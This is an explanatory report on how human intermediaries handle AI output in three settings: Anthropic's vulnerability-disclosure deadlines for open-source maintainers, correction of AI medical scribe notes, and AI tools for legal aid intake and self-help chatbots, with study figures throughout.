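CERT/CC is one of the outside coordinators that Anthropic could turn to after 15 days without a response. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that it first tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to reach the vendor and starts planning for publication after 45 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC chooses cases based on the flaw's scope and severity and on whether it can add anything. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also coordinates cases. Poireault (2026) wrote in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform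 with More Automation* that CISA has taken reports through its own platform, VINCE-NT, since 17 September, replacing one that CERT/CC built.

CERT/CC's timetable fits poorly with Anthropic's. Anthropic intends to publish when the original deadline expires, even if a coordinator has become involved. A coordinator that takes on a high-severity flaw on day 15 therefore has 15 days to find somebody, explain the problem and get a fix out, a third of the time CERT/CC normally allows. Unless Anthropic extends the deadline in such cases, the coordinator may manage little more than a warning.

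When maintainers don't reply to a report, the reason is usually innocent. CERT/CC attributes the silence to people's attention shifting elsewhere. It advises reporters to keep trying and to send a final notice before they publish, perhaps with a draft of the text. Sharing the draft sometimes reveals a technical misunderstanding.

A project may also have announced a period when it won't handle reports. By the summer of 2026, curl's maintainers were so worn out that they stopped handling vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except for customers with paid support. Under the new rules, a high-severity flaw reported on 30 June would have gone to a coordinator in mid-July, and Anthropic could have published it on 30 July, while the team was still on holiday. Anthropic could extend the deadline in such a case, but the intermediary has to notice the announcement first. The right channel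 for reports can also change. During 2026 curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then back, and since October it has asked for low- and medium-severity reports on GitHub and the rest on HackerOne.

### Short deadlines against the maintainer's pace

Anthropic's main argument for shorter deadlines is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so a long wait leaves users exposed to attackers who already know about them. AI can also help write the fixes. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so distributing patches slowly is dangerous too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy for faster patches and releases.

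The case against shorter deadlines starts with the people who fix the flaws. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites 88,601 new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, by 29 October 2026, up 125% on a year earlier. A large share falls on open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers handle them. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed cannot override a process that depends on people and trust. CERT/CC considers even 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help, although its explanation does not address how often AI systems find the same flaw independently.

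Vendors warned Project Zero that a strict deadline may push the reported bug ahead of more serious ones that have no deadline, and that a vendor expecting to miss the deadline may stop trying. Both seem at least as likely in a volunteer project, which has nobody to reassign. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change, giving vendors nearly 14 months' notice of the 30-day limit. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice, and it reports to open-source projects, many of which have far less capacity than the companies Project Zero consulted. Its extensions and promise to pace reports soften this considerably, but they depend on a maintainer having time to ask.

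The two-week average that Anthropic gave in May for patching serious flaws is weak evidence that 30 days is enough, because it can include only flaws that had been patched. In November, Anthropic still knew of no patch for most of those it had reported. The curl flaw that Tong reported is a useful test because almost everything went right. The curl team confirmed it within hours and cut the time between releases from eight weeks to six. If the previous release came out on 2 September as planned, the fix reached users 29 days after the report. On the normal schedule, it would have taken 43 days, which Anthropic's new rules would allow only with an extension.

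In principle, Anthropic can keep both promises, because the deadline starts when it sends a report and it can choose when to send each one. The volunteer with five hours a week has about 21 hours in 30 days, which is enough to review between two and 21 reports but leaves no time to fix anything. Anthropic could send two or three reports and hold the rest.

If other people are likely to find the same flaws, holding a finding back is as dangerous to users as leaving it unfixed, and the maintainer cannot begin work on it. Anthropic's best argument for short deadlines is therefore also an argument against slow pacing. The policy does not say whether this argument or the pacing should take priority, and it sets no limit on how long a finding may wait to be sent.

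Sending the most serious findings first reduces the harm. Agreeing on a maximum number of open reports instead of a weekly rate would also help, because each new report would go out only when the maintainer had closed an old one. A maintainer who fixes things quickly would then receive more, and one who falls ill would not return to 30 reports with the deadline already past.

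## Correcting machine-written medical notes

Every visit that uses an AI scribe produces a draft note, and somebody has to correct it before another clinician relies on it, which may be the next morning. A clinic can't ask for its notes to arrive more slowly, as a software project can with bug reports.

Usually the clinician who saw the patient checks the draft alone and signs it. This arrangement has no intermediary, because the clinician both receives the machine's output and has to act on it. Having been in the room helps the clinician a great deal, but the checking has to be done between patients or in the evening. Alternatively, a human scribe can compare the draft with the recording, correct it and mark anything doubtful before the clinician reads and signs it. The scribe can replay the recording, but knows only what the microphone picked up and usually has less medical training.

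Most research on human scribes is about people who follow the visit and write the note without an AI draft. Comparing those scribes with AI shows which writes the better note, but not how well a person corrects a note written by AI.

### Checking one note

Suppose a 70-year-old man sees a doctor about headaches and brings his wife. He says he stopped his blood pressure tablets last week because they made his ankles swell. The doctor asks about chest pain, and the man answers "uh-uh". His wife mentions that she takes sleeping pills. The doctor listens to the man's heart without comment, then tells him to restart the tablets at 5 mg, half the old dose.

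The reviewer should look for omissions first. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, said in a Federal Practitioner interview, also on The Hospitalist's site, that omissions are harder to spot than inventions because the rest of the note still makes sense. If the draft leaves out that the man had stopped his tablets, for example, it still gives a coherent account of headaches, high blood pressure and a prescription. A reviewer who starts with the draft will tend to check only what is in it, so it is safer to play the recording first or jot down the main points of the visit from memory.

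Short answers are especially easy to lose. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) describes tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, typically by dropping or distorting them. If a patient answers "uh-uh" when asked about chest pain and the note omits it, the next doctor can't tell whether he had chest pain or whether anyone asked.

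To catch invented findings, the reviewer checks each statement in the draft against the visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that drafts in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, wrongly recorded a diabetes diagnosis for one patient and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain for another. The physical examination is the hardest part to check, because an AI scribe can record only what somebody says aloud. If the doctor listened to a patient's heart without describing it, a human scribe will find nothing in the recording to support a draft that says it sounded normal. Only the doctor knows what it sounded like, so the scribe should leave a question there instead of deleting the line.

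Some false statements in notes do come from the conversation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts one of their mock visits, in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "splint" would find a match and might wrongly approve the note, so the reviewer needs to keep listening past the first match.

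An AI scribe could easily put a wife's sleeping pills on her husband's list of medicines. One of the Davis drafts made this mistake with a spouse's anxiety medication. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four simulated visits to six AI scribes and found that extra speakers and unrelated chat made the results less accurate (*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*). The recording is more useful than the transcript for catching this kind of mistake, because a listener can usually tell two voices apart.

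For each drug, the reviewer checks the name, the dose, how often the patient takes it and any conditions. In one study that Atiku and colleagues reviewed, speech recognition almost never got "metoprolol succinate", a common heart drug, right. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that prescribed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, which the clinician corrected to 500 mg. The man's note should say 5 mg and that he is restarting the tablets, because someone who read "continue" wouldn't know he went a week without them.

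The last check compares the draft with the patient's existing record. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe had dropped the "null". Comparing the draft with the result would have revealed the mistake. A human scribe can make that comparison only if the clinic grants access to the record. Some additions also need a clinician's judgement. For example, clinicians in Guo and colleagues' sample narrowed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which starts in one part of the brain and resists drugs.

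### What clinicians change

In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The hospital asked each to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, leaving 356 ratings. The physicians recorded four kinds of error and scored each from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if left uncorrected.

| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
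| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the drafts were free of significant errors, meaning errors scored 4 or 5. This is a high threshold, since one physician gave only a 3 to a draft that wrongly put the patient on methadone, an opioid. By a stricter standard, 68% of the drafts had no recorded problem. At a 5.3% rate of significant errors, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained an error that could do serious harm.

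The physicians rated the draft notes from their own visits, usually on the same day, so they were well placed to notice mistakes. But the count doesn't include errors they missed. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and may have been keener on the software than their colleagues, or more careful with it.

The company that supplied the AI scribe measured how much physicians edited its notes, but could give figures for only 960 individual notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Some physicians changed hardly anything, while one changed an average of 69% of the words.

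Clinicians may have read the 143 notes they left unedited. About two thirds of the rated drafts had no recorded problem, so even a careful reader would have left many alone. A vital correction can also barely raise the editing rate, since restoring "null" to a 200-word note changes half a percent of it. The rate is more useful for following one clinician over time. A drop from changing a tenth of each draft to changing almost nothing is worth investigating, because either the software has improved or the clinician has stopped reading closely.

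*Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* covers a 2025 pilot among advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. Clinicians kept an average of 78% of the AI's text, with individual figures ranging from 20% to 93%. The supplier calls this measure "effort reduction", but a clinic worried about safety could reasonably read a very high figure as a warning.

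Guo and colleagues compared AI drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted the changes into 713 groups of sentences. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of these groups, symptoms in 30%, drugs in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. Clinicians therefore mostly changed the medical content, although some of those changes added detail to a draft that was already correct. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't compare them with recordings, so it can't show which errors clinicians missed.

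### AI scribes against human note-takers

AI's worst results against clinicians come from a study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. The study appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy and usefulness, without knowing who or what had written each one.

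The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest in the back pain case, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes averaged 20.3. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates, so a noisy clinic should probably test an AI scribe on site before buying it.

These were raw drafts, however, and clinicians are supposed to correct them. The clinicians in the study also had no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than the ones they write at work. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a small comparison of 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, in which AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' own notes averaged 34.6. The AI did better on thoroughness and organisation but slightly worse on accuracy. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because a tidy note gives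 less reason for suspicion.

Human scribes seem to leave doctors with less work than AI scribes do. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department* (Morey, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared 426 visits with an AI scribe and 284 with a human one at the Mayo Clinic. For adult patients, the notes were of similar quality, but physicians spent 4.3 minutes on each note with the AI and 1.8 with a human scribe. They also supplied 60% of the text themselves with the AI, compared with 31% with a human scribe. For children, the AI notes scored slightly lower, by less than a point, and took physicians about twice as long.

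Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the chart. Morey and colleagues may be a partial exception, since the notes they scored appear to include the physicians' own additions. If so, physicians brought the AI's notes up to roughly the standard of a human scribe's by spending about two extra minutes per patient. The study had only five physicians, all early adopters, and a less enthusiastic doctor might not spend the extra time.

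Mass General Brigham's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026), a much larger study using records from more than 198,000 emergency visits, reports a similar result for time. Compared with visits without a scribe, human scribes saved physicians about 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes about 1.6. Over a shift of 20 patients, that is about an hour saved with human scribes and half an hour with AI scribes. Physicians did not see more patients per hour with either. Scribes were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from which doctors used them and for which patients.

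Outside emergency departments, how much time AI saves depends on the product and the person. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice (2025)* reports a randomised trial with 238 physicians. According to Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, one of the trial's two AI scribes cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, followed 46 clinicians whose average time on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment. But one of them found that checking and correcting a note took at least as long as writing it had. The notes also grew by about a fifth, so the next reader has more to read.

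### What a second checker adds

The best direct evidence on adding a person to correct the notes predates today's AI scribes. In Zhou and colleagues' 2018 study of dictated notes, transcriptionists removed most of the software's errors. Zhou and colleagues also counted the errors that two physicians judged could affect a patient's care. A trained listener replayed each recording at different speeds to establish what the doctor had said.

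| Version of the note | Notes with an important error, out of 217 | Important errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists cut the total by 91%, and physicians then roughly halved what was left. The physicians were still useful, but they might not have caught all 468 errors on their own. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out so that the physician can fill them in, and Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes with the marks still there. In three of them, the missing word was important. A physician who signs a note with a visible gap probably hasn't read it closely, and a wrong word that looks right is much harder to notice than a gap.

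Two careful people can also miss the same error. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

These results apply only partly to AI scribes. A doctor who dictates says nearly everything that belongs in the note, so the transcriptionist mainly has to match words to sounds. An AI scribe condenses a conversation, and whoever corrects its draft has to decide what matters. For the man with headaches, a transcriptionist's skills would help with the dose but less with deciding whether his swollen ankles belong in the note. But today's drafts contain far fewer garbled words than the software of 2016 produced, so there may be less for a second person to fix. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites the fall from 63.6% to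 7.8% when discussing how clinicians edit AI drafts, but the figure comes from dictation and includes a transcriptionist's work.

Some companies now sell human review of AI scribes' drafts and claim large gains from it. No independent study appears to have tested the service with a current AI scribe, and Anderson's remark suggests that researchers have barely begun to study even the clinician's own edits. A clinic considering the service could run a modest test by sending half of its drafts, chosen at random, to a human scribe before the clinician sees them, then having someone compare a sample of signed notes from both halves with the recordings. It would need to count the important errors left in each half and the minutes everybody spent, because it could easily pay for a scribe and save the clinician no time.

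### What a poorly funded clinic can afford

Human scribes who sit in on visits are expensive because each can serve only one clinician at a time. Wolfe and Welsh cite a review of 20 emergency medicine studies that estimated, with low certainty, that a scribe lets a clinician see about one more patient per ten-hour shift. The review found no data on whether scribes made notes more accurate, and noted that studies rarely report the full cost of hiring, training and supervising them.

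AI scribes are easier to afford, but they don't necessarily bring in enough revenue to cover their fees. A commentator in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Physicians give AI scribes a thumbs-up!* (2025) argues that one or two extra patients a month should cover the cost. Wolfe and Welsh cite a study of 1,565 physicians in which adopting an AI scribe was associated with about $3,044 more revenue per physician per year. At that rate, a clinic would break even if the scribe cost about $250 a month per physician. But a clinic that is funded by a fixed grant, or treats people who can't pay, earns nothing extra from another visit and must cover the whole fee from other funds.

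A human scribe who only corrects drafts costs less than one who attends every visit. *For the record* reports that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft in simulations. If a scribe worked at the same speed for a clinician with 20 visits a day, the corrections would take an hour and a half. At an assumed $20 an hour, this would cost $30 a day, or $6,600 over 220 working days, more than twice the extra revenue that Wolfe and Welsh cite.

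The clinic could still come out ahead, because the clinician's time is worth more than the scribe's. If the scribe saved the clinician 45 minutes a day, and the clinician's time cost $100 an hour, the clinic would gain $75 of time for its $30. But it would still have to find the $30 in cash for the scribe's wages, because the doctor would use the saved time to go home earlier. That may be well worth it for a clinic that struggles to keep its doctors.

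A clinic that can't afford a second person can at least rate a sample of its drafts to find out how bad they are. Physicians in the Davis pilot needed a median of 38 seconds to enter each rating, so 20 ratings would take about 13 minutes on top of reading the drafts. The sample should reflect the patients the clinic sees. Wolfe and Welsh cite tests, published in 2020, in which five commercial speech recognition systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The systems have improved since then, but a clinic shouldn't assume that the gap has closed. If drafts are worse for some patients, the clinician needs to spend more time on their notes, or may find it quicker to write them by hand.

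Some clinics will in practice depend on patients to find the mistakes. Stanciuc, citing the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, reports that patients in England are often the ones who notice them. Showing patients their notes is cheap and catches some errors. It works best for things patients know about themselves, such as which drugs they take. One AI scribe recorded a doctor as telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Few patients could correct a technical error such as "null demyelination".

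### Who answers for a signed error

The clinician who signs a note is generally responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it. Doctors already answered for notes that human scribes and transcriptionists had prepared, so Yesil Science's *AI scribes shift malpractice risk to doctors* (2026) probably overstates the change when it describes the spread of AI scribes as a massive shift of liability. The bigger change is that a clinic that replaces its transcriptionists with an AI scribe removes a check on the notes, while the doctor remains just as responsible for them.

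To win a claim over a wrong note, a patient in the United States or England usually has to show that the care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused harm. A note that says 10 mg instead of 5 mg might lead to a claim if another doctor relied on it and the patient fell ill, but not if the pharmacist caught the error. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis in which incorrect information in electronic records contributed to 20% of the malpractice cases reviewed. Hospitals and clinics often share the liability when they employ the clinician. Whether the AI scribe's maker pays anything depends largely on its contract with the clinic, so a clinic should read the liability clauses before it signs.

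English clinics can't cite a regulator's approval of the software either. Stanciuc reports that England's health service uses 27 AI scribes and that the medicines regulator has classified none of them as a medical device. The scribes therefore don't have to go through the safety testing that medical devices do before clinics can use them.

A clinician who works with a human scribe still has to sign the note and is still responsible for it. The scribe reduces the number of errors the clinician has to find, and can leave a useful record if the clinic keeps the draft, the scribe's corrections and the final note. That record can also count against the clinician. If the scribe wrote "dose unclear, please confirm" beside a patient's blood pressure tablets and the clinician signed without answering, the clinician would find it hard to argue that the error was impossible to spot.

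## Sorting legal problems and guiding the people who have them

People who sue without a lawyer sign their own court papers and are responsible for them, much as clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign. But they often can't tell whether a document is any good, and the court has to deal with it either way. US federal courts cannot simply decline to hear cases, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

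The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a plaintiff named Sauve, who was living in his car. After a judge dismissed his first case, he used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint and added 50 more filings. The court had to read and catalogue every one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz ordered staff to shred anything else Sauve sent.

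### What reaches a court when nobody stands in between

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) measures how common self-representation has become, using records of about 4.6 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For 54 of the 94 district courts, it also counts docket entries, the filings, orders and scheduling notices recorded in a case.

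For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had someone representing themselves. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases went from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs.

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. This increase reflects both more cases and more entries per case, which rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* counts the growth in cases twice by treating the 158% as extra work on top of it. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23%.

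To look for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, but the share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably underrepresents those from people without one, so the 18% doesn't measure how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

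Shah and Levy find the pattern of growth hard to explain without AI, partly because the growth is concentrated in cases such as civil rights complaints, where many people already represented themselves, and there has been little in fields such as patents. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the same models at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

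Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was rising and that federal agencies stopped bringing many cases for ordinary people in 2025. Rising debt is a poor explanation because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The agencies' withdrawal would produce more plaintiffs, but it can't explain the jump in fiscal 2024, which ended before the withdrawal began. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, though nobody can say how much.

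Self-represented cases end much as they did before AI. Among those that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because the number of cases has about doubled, settlements went from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, so more people may be getting something from their cases. Dismissals also doubled, to more than 2,500 a quarter.

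Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints that read like AI writing with others from the same period. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and they did not win more often. The classification relies on writing style, and the AI-like complaints came more often from first-time plaintiffs, so AI may not have caused the higher dismissal rate. Still, a well-written complaint is little use to someone who has no legal claim or has come to the wrong court. Legal aid offices try to check for both problems before anyone writes a complaint.

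### Naming the problem

Intake is the first conversation between a legal aid office and a person asking for help. In North Carolina, roughly 400,000 people contact Legal Aid's helpline each year, according to WFDD's *Legal Aid North Carolina launches AI tool help close justice gap*. For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke interviewed staff and vendors in autumn 2025 and found that some offices had already built AI intake tools while others didn't know where to start.

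The first step is to classify the legal problem, which the Oregon State Bar does for online referrals with a classifier called FETCH. FETCH gives a written description of the problem and a list of 244 legal categories to three inexpensive language models, combines their answers with those of two older tools in a weighted vote, and shows the applicant the top two categories.

Steenhuis (2025), in *That's So FETCH*, tested the FETCH classifier on 419 real queries that legal professionals at the Bar had already labelled. It scored 97.37%, slightly above GPT-5 on its own. An answer passed if either of its two guesses was the right label, and could pass with half credit if only the broad area was right. About 300 of the queries had only a broad label, such as family law, so the result is weaker evidence of accuracy on the finer categories.

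FETCH made 11 errors, though Steenhuis thinks four were probably mistakes by the people who labelled the queries. In one clear software error, a driver who owed money after a crash asked about payment plans. FETCH classified the query as an injury or property damage case, but the driver needed help with a debt.

A person still has to decide which problem matters most to the caller, and whether there is a legal problem at all. FETCH's test included only 19 queries without a legal problem, too few to show how well it recognises them. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) recall a woman who told a new attorney that a voodoo doll was harming her. Software could easily have sent her away after correctly sorting that statement as not a legal problem. The attorney kept asking questions, learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and helped her get a restraining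 order.

FETCH can also ask applicants questions. Seven intake staff in Oregon tried an early version and complained about legal jargon, duplicate questions and requests for things the applicant had already said. Steenhuis and Harvey rewrote the instructions, and the pass rate given by an AI judge rose from 83% to 90%. But an experienced attorney who compared two of the rewritten versions slightly preferred the one the AI judge had scored lower, and disliked both most of the time. Staff were much happier once GPT-5 replaced one of the cheap models, a change that would add about $300 a year to the Bar's costs.

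Steenhuis and Harvey then wrote 200 scenarios, each with a hidden fact that should change the category. FETCH asked a question that would reveal the fact in 138 of them, and reached the expected category in 90 of those. It asked such a question in only two of the 20 scenarios about domestic violence. In one scenario, an applicant wanted to separate from a partner but had not mentioned that the partner had cut off access to their bank account. FETCH's high score on real queries measures how well it sorts what people write down, and frightened people may leave out the most important facts.

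### Checking eligibility

Next, the office checks whether it can take the case. Some conditions, such as income and location, are easy to put into ordinary code. Others are harder, because each office sets its own priorities and may change them from week to week as grants begin and end. The office also has to make sure it doesn't already represent the other side.

*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a tool built for tenants in Missouri seeking legal aid, who could wait on hold for hours before learning that they didn't qualify. A language model reads the legal aid office's rules and the tenant's description, then replies that the tenant probably qualifies, probably doesn't, or needs to answer another question. Tenants also get the office's phone number and a warning that the AI can be wrong.

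The test paired 16 invented scenarios with the rules of three legal aid programmes, which gave each of eight models 48 decisions to make. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, agreed with the researchers on about four in five decisions. In two of the disagreements, the model was right and the researchers had misread the rules. The model also made errors, such as failing to connect a tenant's support animal with disability discrimination. When another tenant wrote "I need help fighting this in court", it didn't recognise that the court might already have set a trial date.

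Across all eight models, the most common errors were unnecessary questions (83) and wrong acceptances (49), with only three wrong refusals. Wrong acceptances are better for tenants than wrong refusals, because staff can correct a wrong acceptance on the phone, while someone who reads "you don't qualify" may never call. However, they leave staff with more calls. The models are now two years old and newer ones would probably do better, but the office should still have a person review refusals.

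A supervising attorney also reviewed 11 simulated conversations with the tool. The attorney wanted more questions asked in about seven of them, but gave the tool the highest score for overall satisfaction. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant, while the tool was only meant to screen for whether a call was worthwhile.

### An eviction enquiry with the wrong label

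The third task is to spot deadlines and danger. Suppose a tenant receives court papers on a Monday and has five working days to answer in writing, roughly the time Florida allows. On Wednesday she writes to a legal aid office: "My heating has been broken since January, so I stopped paying rent. Now my landlord wants me out and I have to fight it."

The software labels this "repairs", which is partly right. In this invented office, staff call clients with eviction cases the same day and clients with repair cases within five working days.

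| Day | If the label is "eviction" | If the label is "repairs" |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | An intake worker calls and asks for a photo of the papers | The enquiry joins the repairs queue |
| Friday | A lawyer helps her file an answer | She is still waiting |
| Monday | The deadline passes with her answer on file | The deadline passes with no answer |
| Wednesday | She prepares for a hearing | An intake worker calls, two days too late |

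By the second Wednesday, the landlord may have asked for a default judgment, which a court can give when the other side doesn't respond. If the court grants it, a lawyer would have to persuade the court to reopen the case before anyone could argue about the heating, and the tenant could lose her home despite having a good defence.

A test could still count this enquiry as a success if the software offered "repairs" first and "eviction" second, because the right answer would be within two guesses. But the tenant might well choose "repairs", since she sees the broken heating as the start of the trouble. An office testing such a tool should therefore count how often urgent cases reach the urgent queue, as well as how often the labels are right.

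The most useful question an intake worker can ask is whether the client has received court papers, and when. Software can ask this too, and FETCH asks follow-up questions when someone writes only "I am getting kicked out". The office could also ask everyone with a housing problem, whatever label the problem is given, without using AI. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest a similar set of fixed questions for family cases, where experts recommend always asking about domestic violence.

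Somebody should then look at the papers, because tenants can easily mistake a landlord's warning notice for a court summons. If a tenant has only a notice, the time to answer a lawsuit hasn't started. The notice may also contain an error that gives her a defence. Stanford Law School describes a proposed AI tool that would help volunteers find such errors in a photo of the notice. The volunteer would still need to ask the tenant how and when she received the notice, since the photo may not show that.

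The worker has to judge whether the caller is in danger and whether it is safe to talk. A woman whose partner is in the room may answer "no" to every question about violence. An intake worker who hears her hesitate can offer to call back later, while an online form will probably record the "no" and go to the next question.

### Choosing how much help to give

Finally, the office has to choose whether to represent the person in full, give brief advice or refer them elsewhere. Stanford Law School reports that legal aid organisations turned away about half of nearly two million requests in 2022. It also describes an AI agent, designed with a legal aid office in San Bernardino, California, that would interview people with housing problems and write a summary for staff.

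A summary saves the staff time, but somebody still has to decide who gets the lawyer. If the tenant with the broken heating speaks confidently and has kept her letters to the landlord, an hour's advice may be enough for her to file an answer and attend the hearing. Another tenant with the same defence might need full representation because he can't read the papers. The person who chooses between them should be accountable to the office and able to explain the choice to the tenant who gets less help.

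People who get neither a lawyer nor an appointment may end up with a chatbot. Legal Aid of North Carolina launched one called LIA in July 2024. The organization's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025) explains that LIA answers only from documents that staff have written and approved, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. The staff act as intermediaries by reviewing the source material in advance, but they don't review each answer, so a correct document can still produce the wrong answer for a particular user.

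For *Audit Report for Legal Information Assistant (LIA)*, Porcaro (2025) and a class at Duke University reviewed conversations from the chatbot's first six months. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) credits the audit with improvements to LIA but gives no error rate. The main difficulty Porcaro describes is that people tell emotional, incomplete stories in no particular order, and a chatbot may answer the wrong part. He wants tools designed so that users don't have to catch every mistake alone before they file something and lose their rights.

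Nevada's courts offer a similar chatbot for family law. Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues audited it in *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (2026), and Duke Law reports that they rated answers from 1,462 sessions. About 46% were helpful and gave the user a next step. About 1%, or roughly 15 sessions, were harmful, meaning that the answer was wrong or misleading and might hurt someone who followed it. That rate may be acceptable if those people merely went to the wrong office, but not if they were in danger at home. The auditors recommended that the chatbot better detect high-risk situations and suggest calling 911 or child protective services.

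General chatbots may be riskier. In Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, people rated 12 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Individual raters flagged five as potentially harmful, for example because a parent could miss a deadline. Twelve answers are far too few to give a reliable rate. In one of the errors, a chatbot diagnosed a child with a disability from a short description and built a legal strategy on that diagnosis. A lawyer would first have asked whether anyone had evaluated the child.

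### Who may give legal advice

Legal Aid of North Carolina admits that LIA's caution may frustrate people who want more detailed guidance. The caution is deliberate, partly because US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions, and breaking these rules is a crime in many states. Definitions of legal practice vary, but they usually let anyone give legal information and only lawyers give legal advice, which applies the law to one person's situation.

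A navigator could therefore tell the tenant that people in her state have five working days to answer an eviction suit. Telling her to file by Monday and use the broken heating as her defence would probably count as advice. A navigator in a legal aid office can usually do more than one in a library or a tenants' group, because a legal aid lawyer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. So who can be an intermediary depends largely on the rules, which leave the fewest options in places with no legal aid lawyer nearby.

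The case for the rules is that clients can't easily judge legal advice, and may find out it was bad only after they lose. Lawyers have training, must keep clients' secrets, and can lose their licences. People without these obligations have done damage. In the United States, some swindlers call themselves "notarios" to attract immigrants from countries where a notario is a highly qualified lawyer, then ruin their cases. Software companies can mislead people too. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one.

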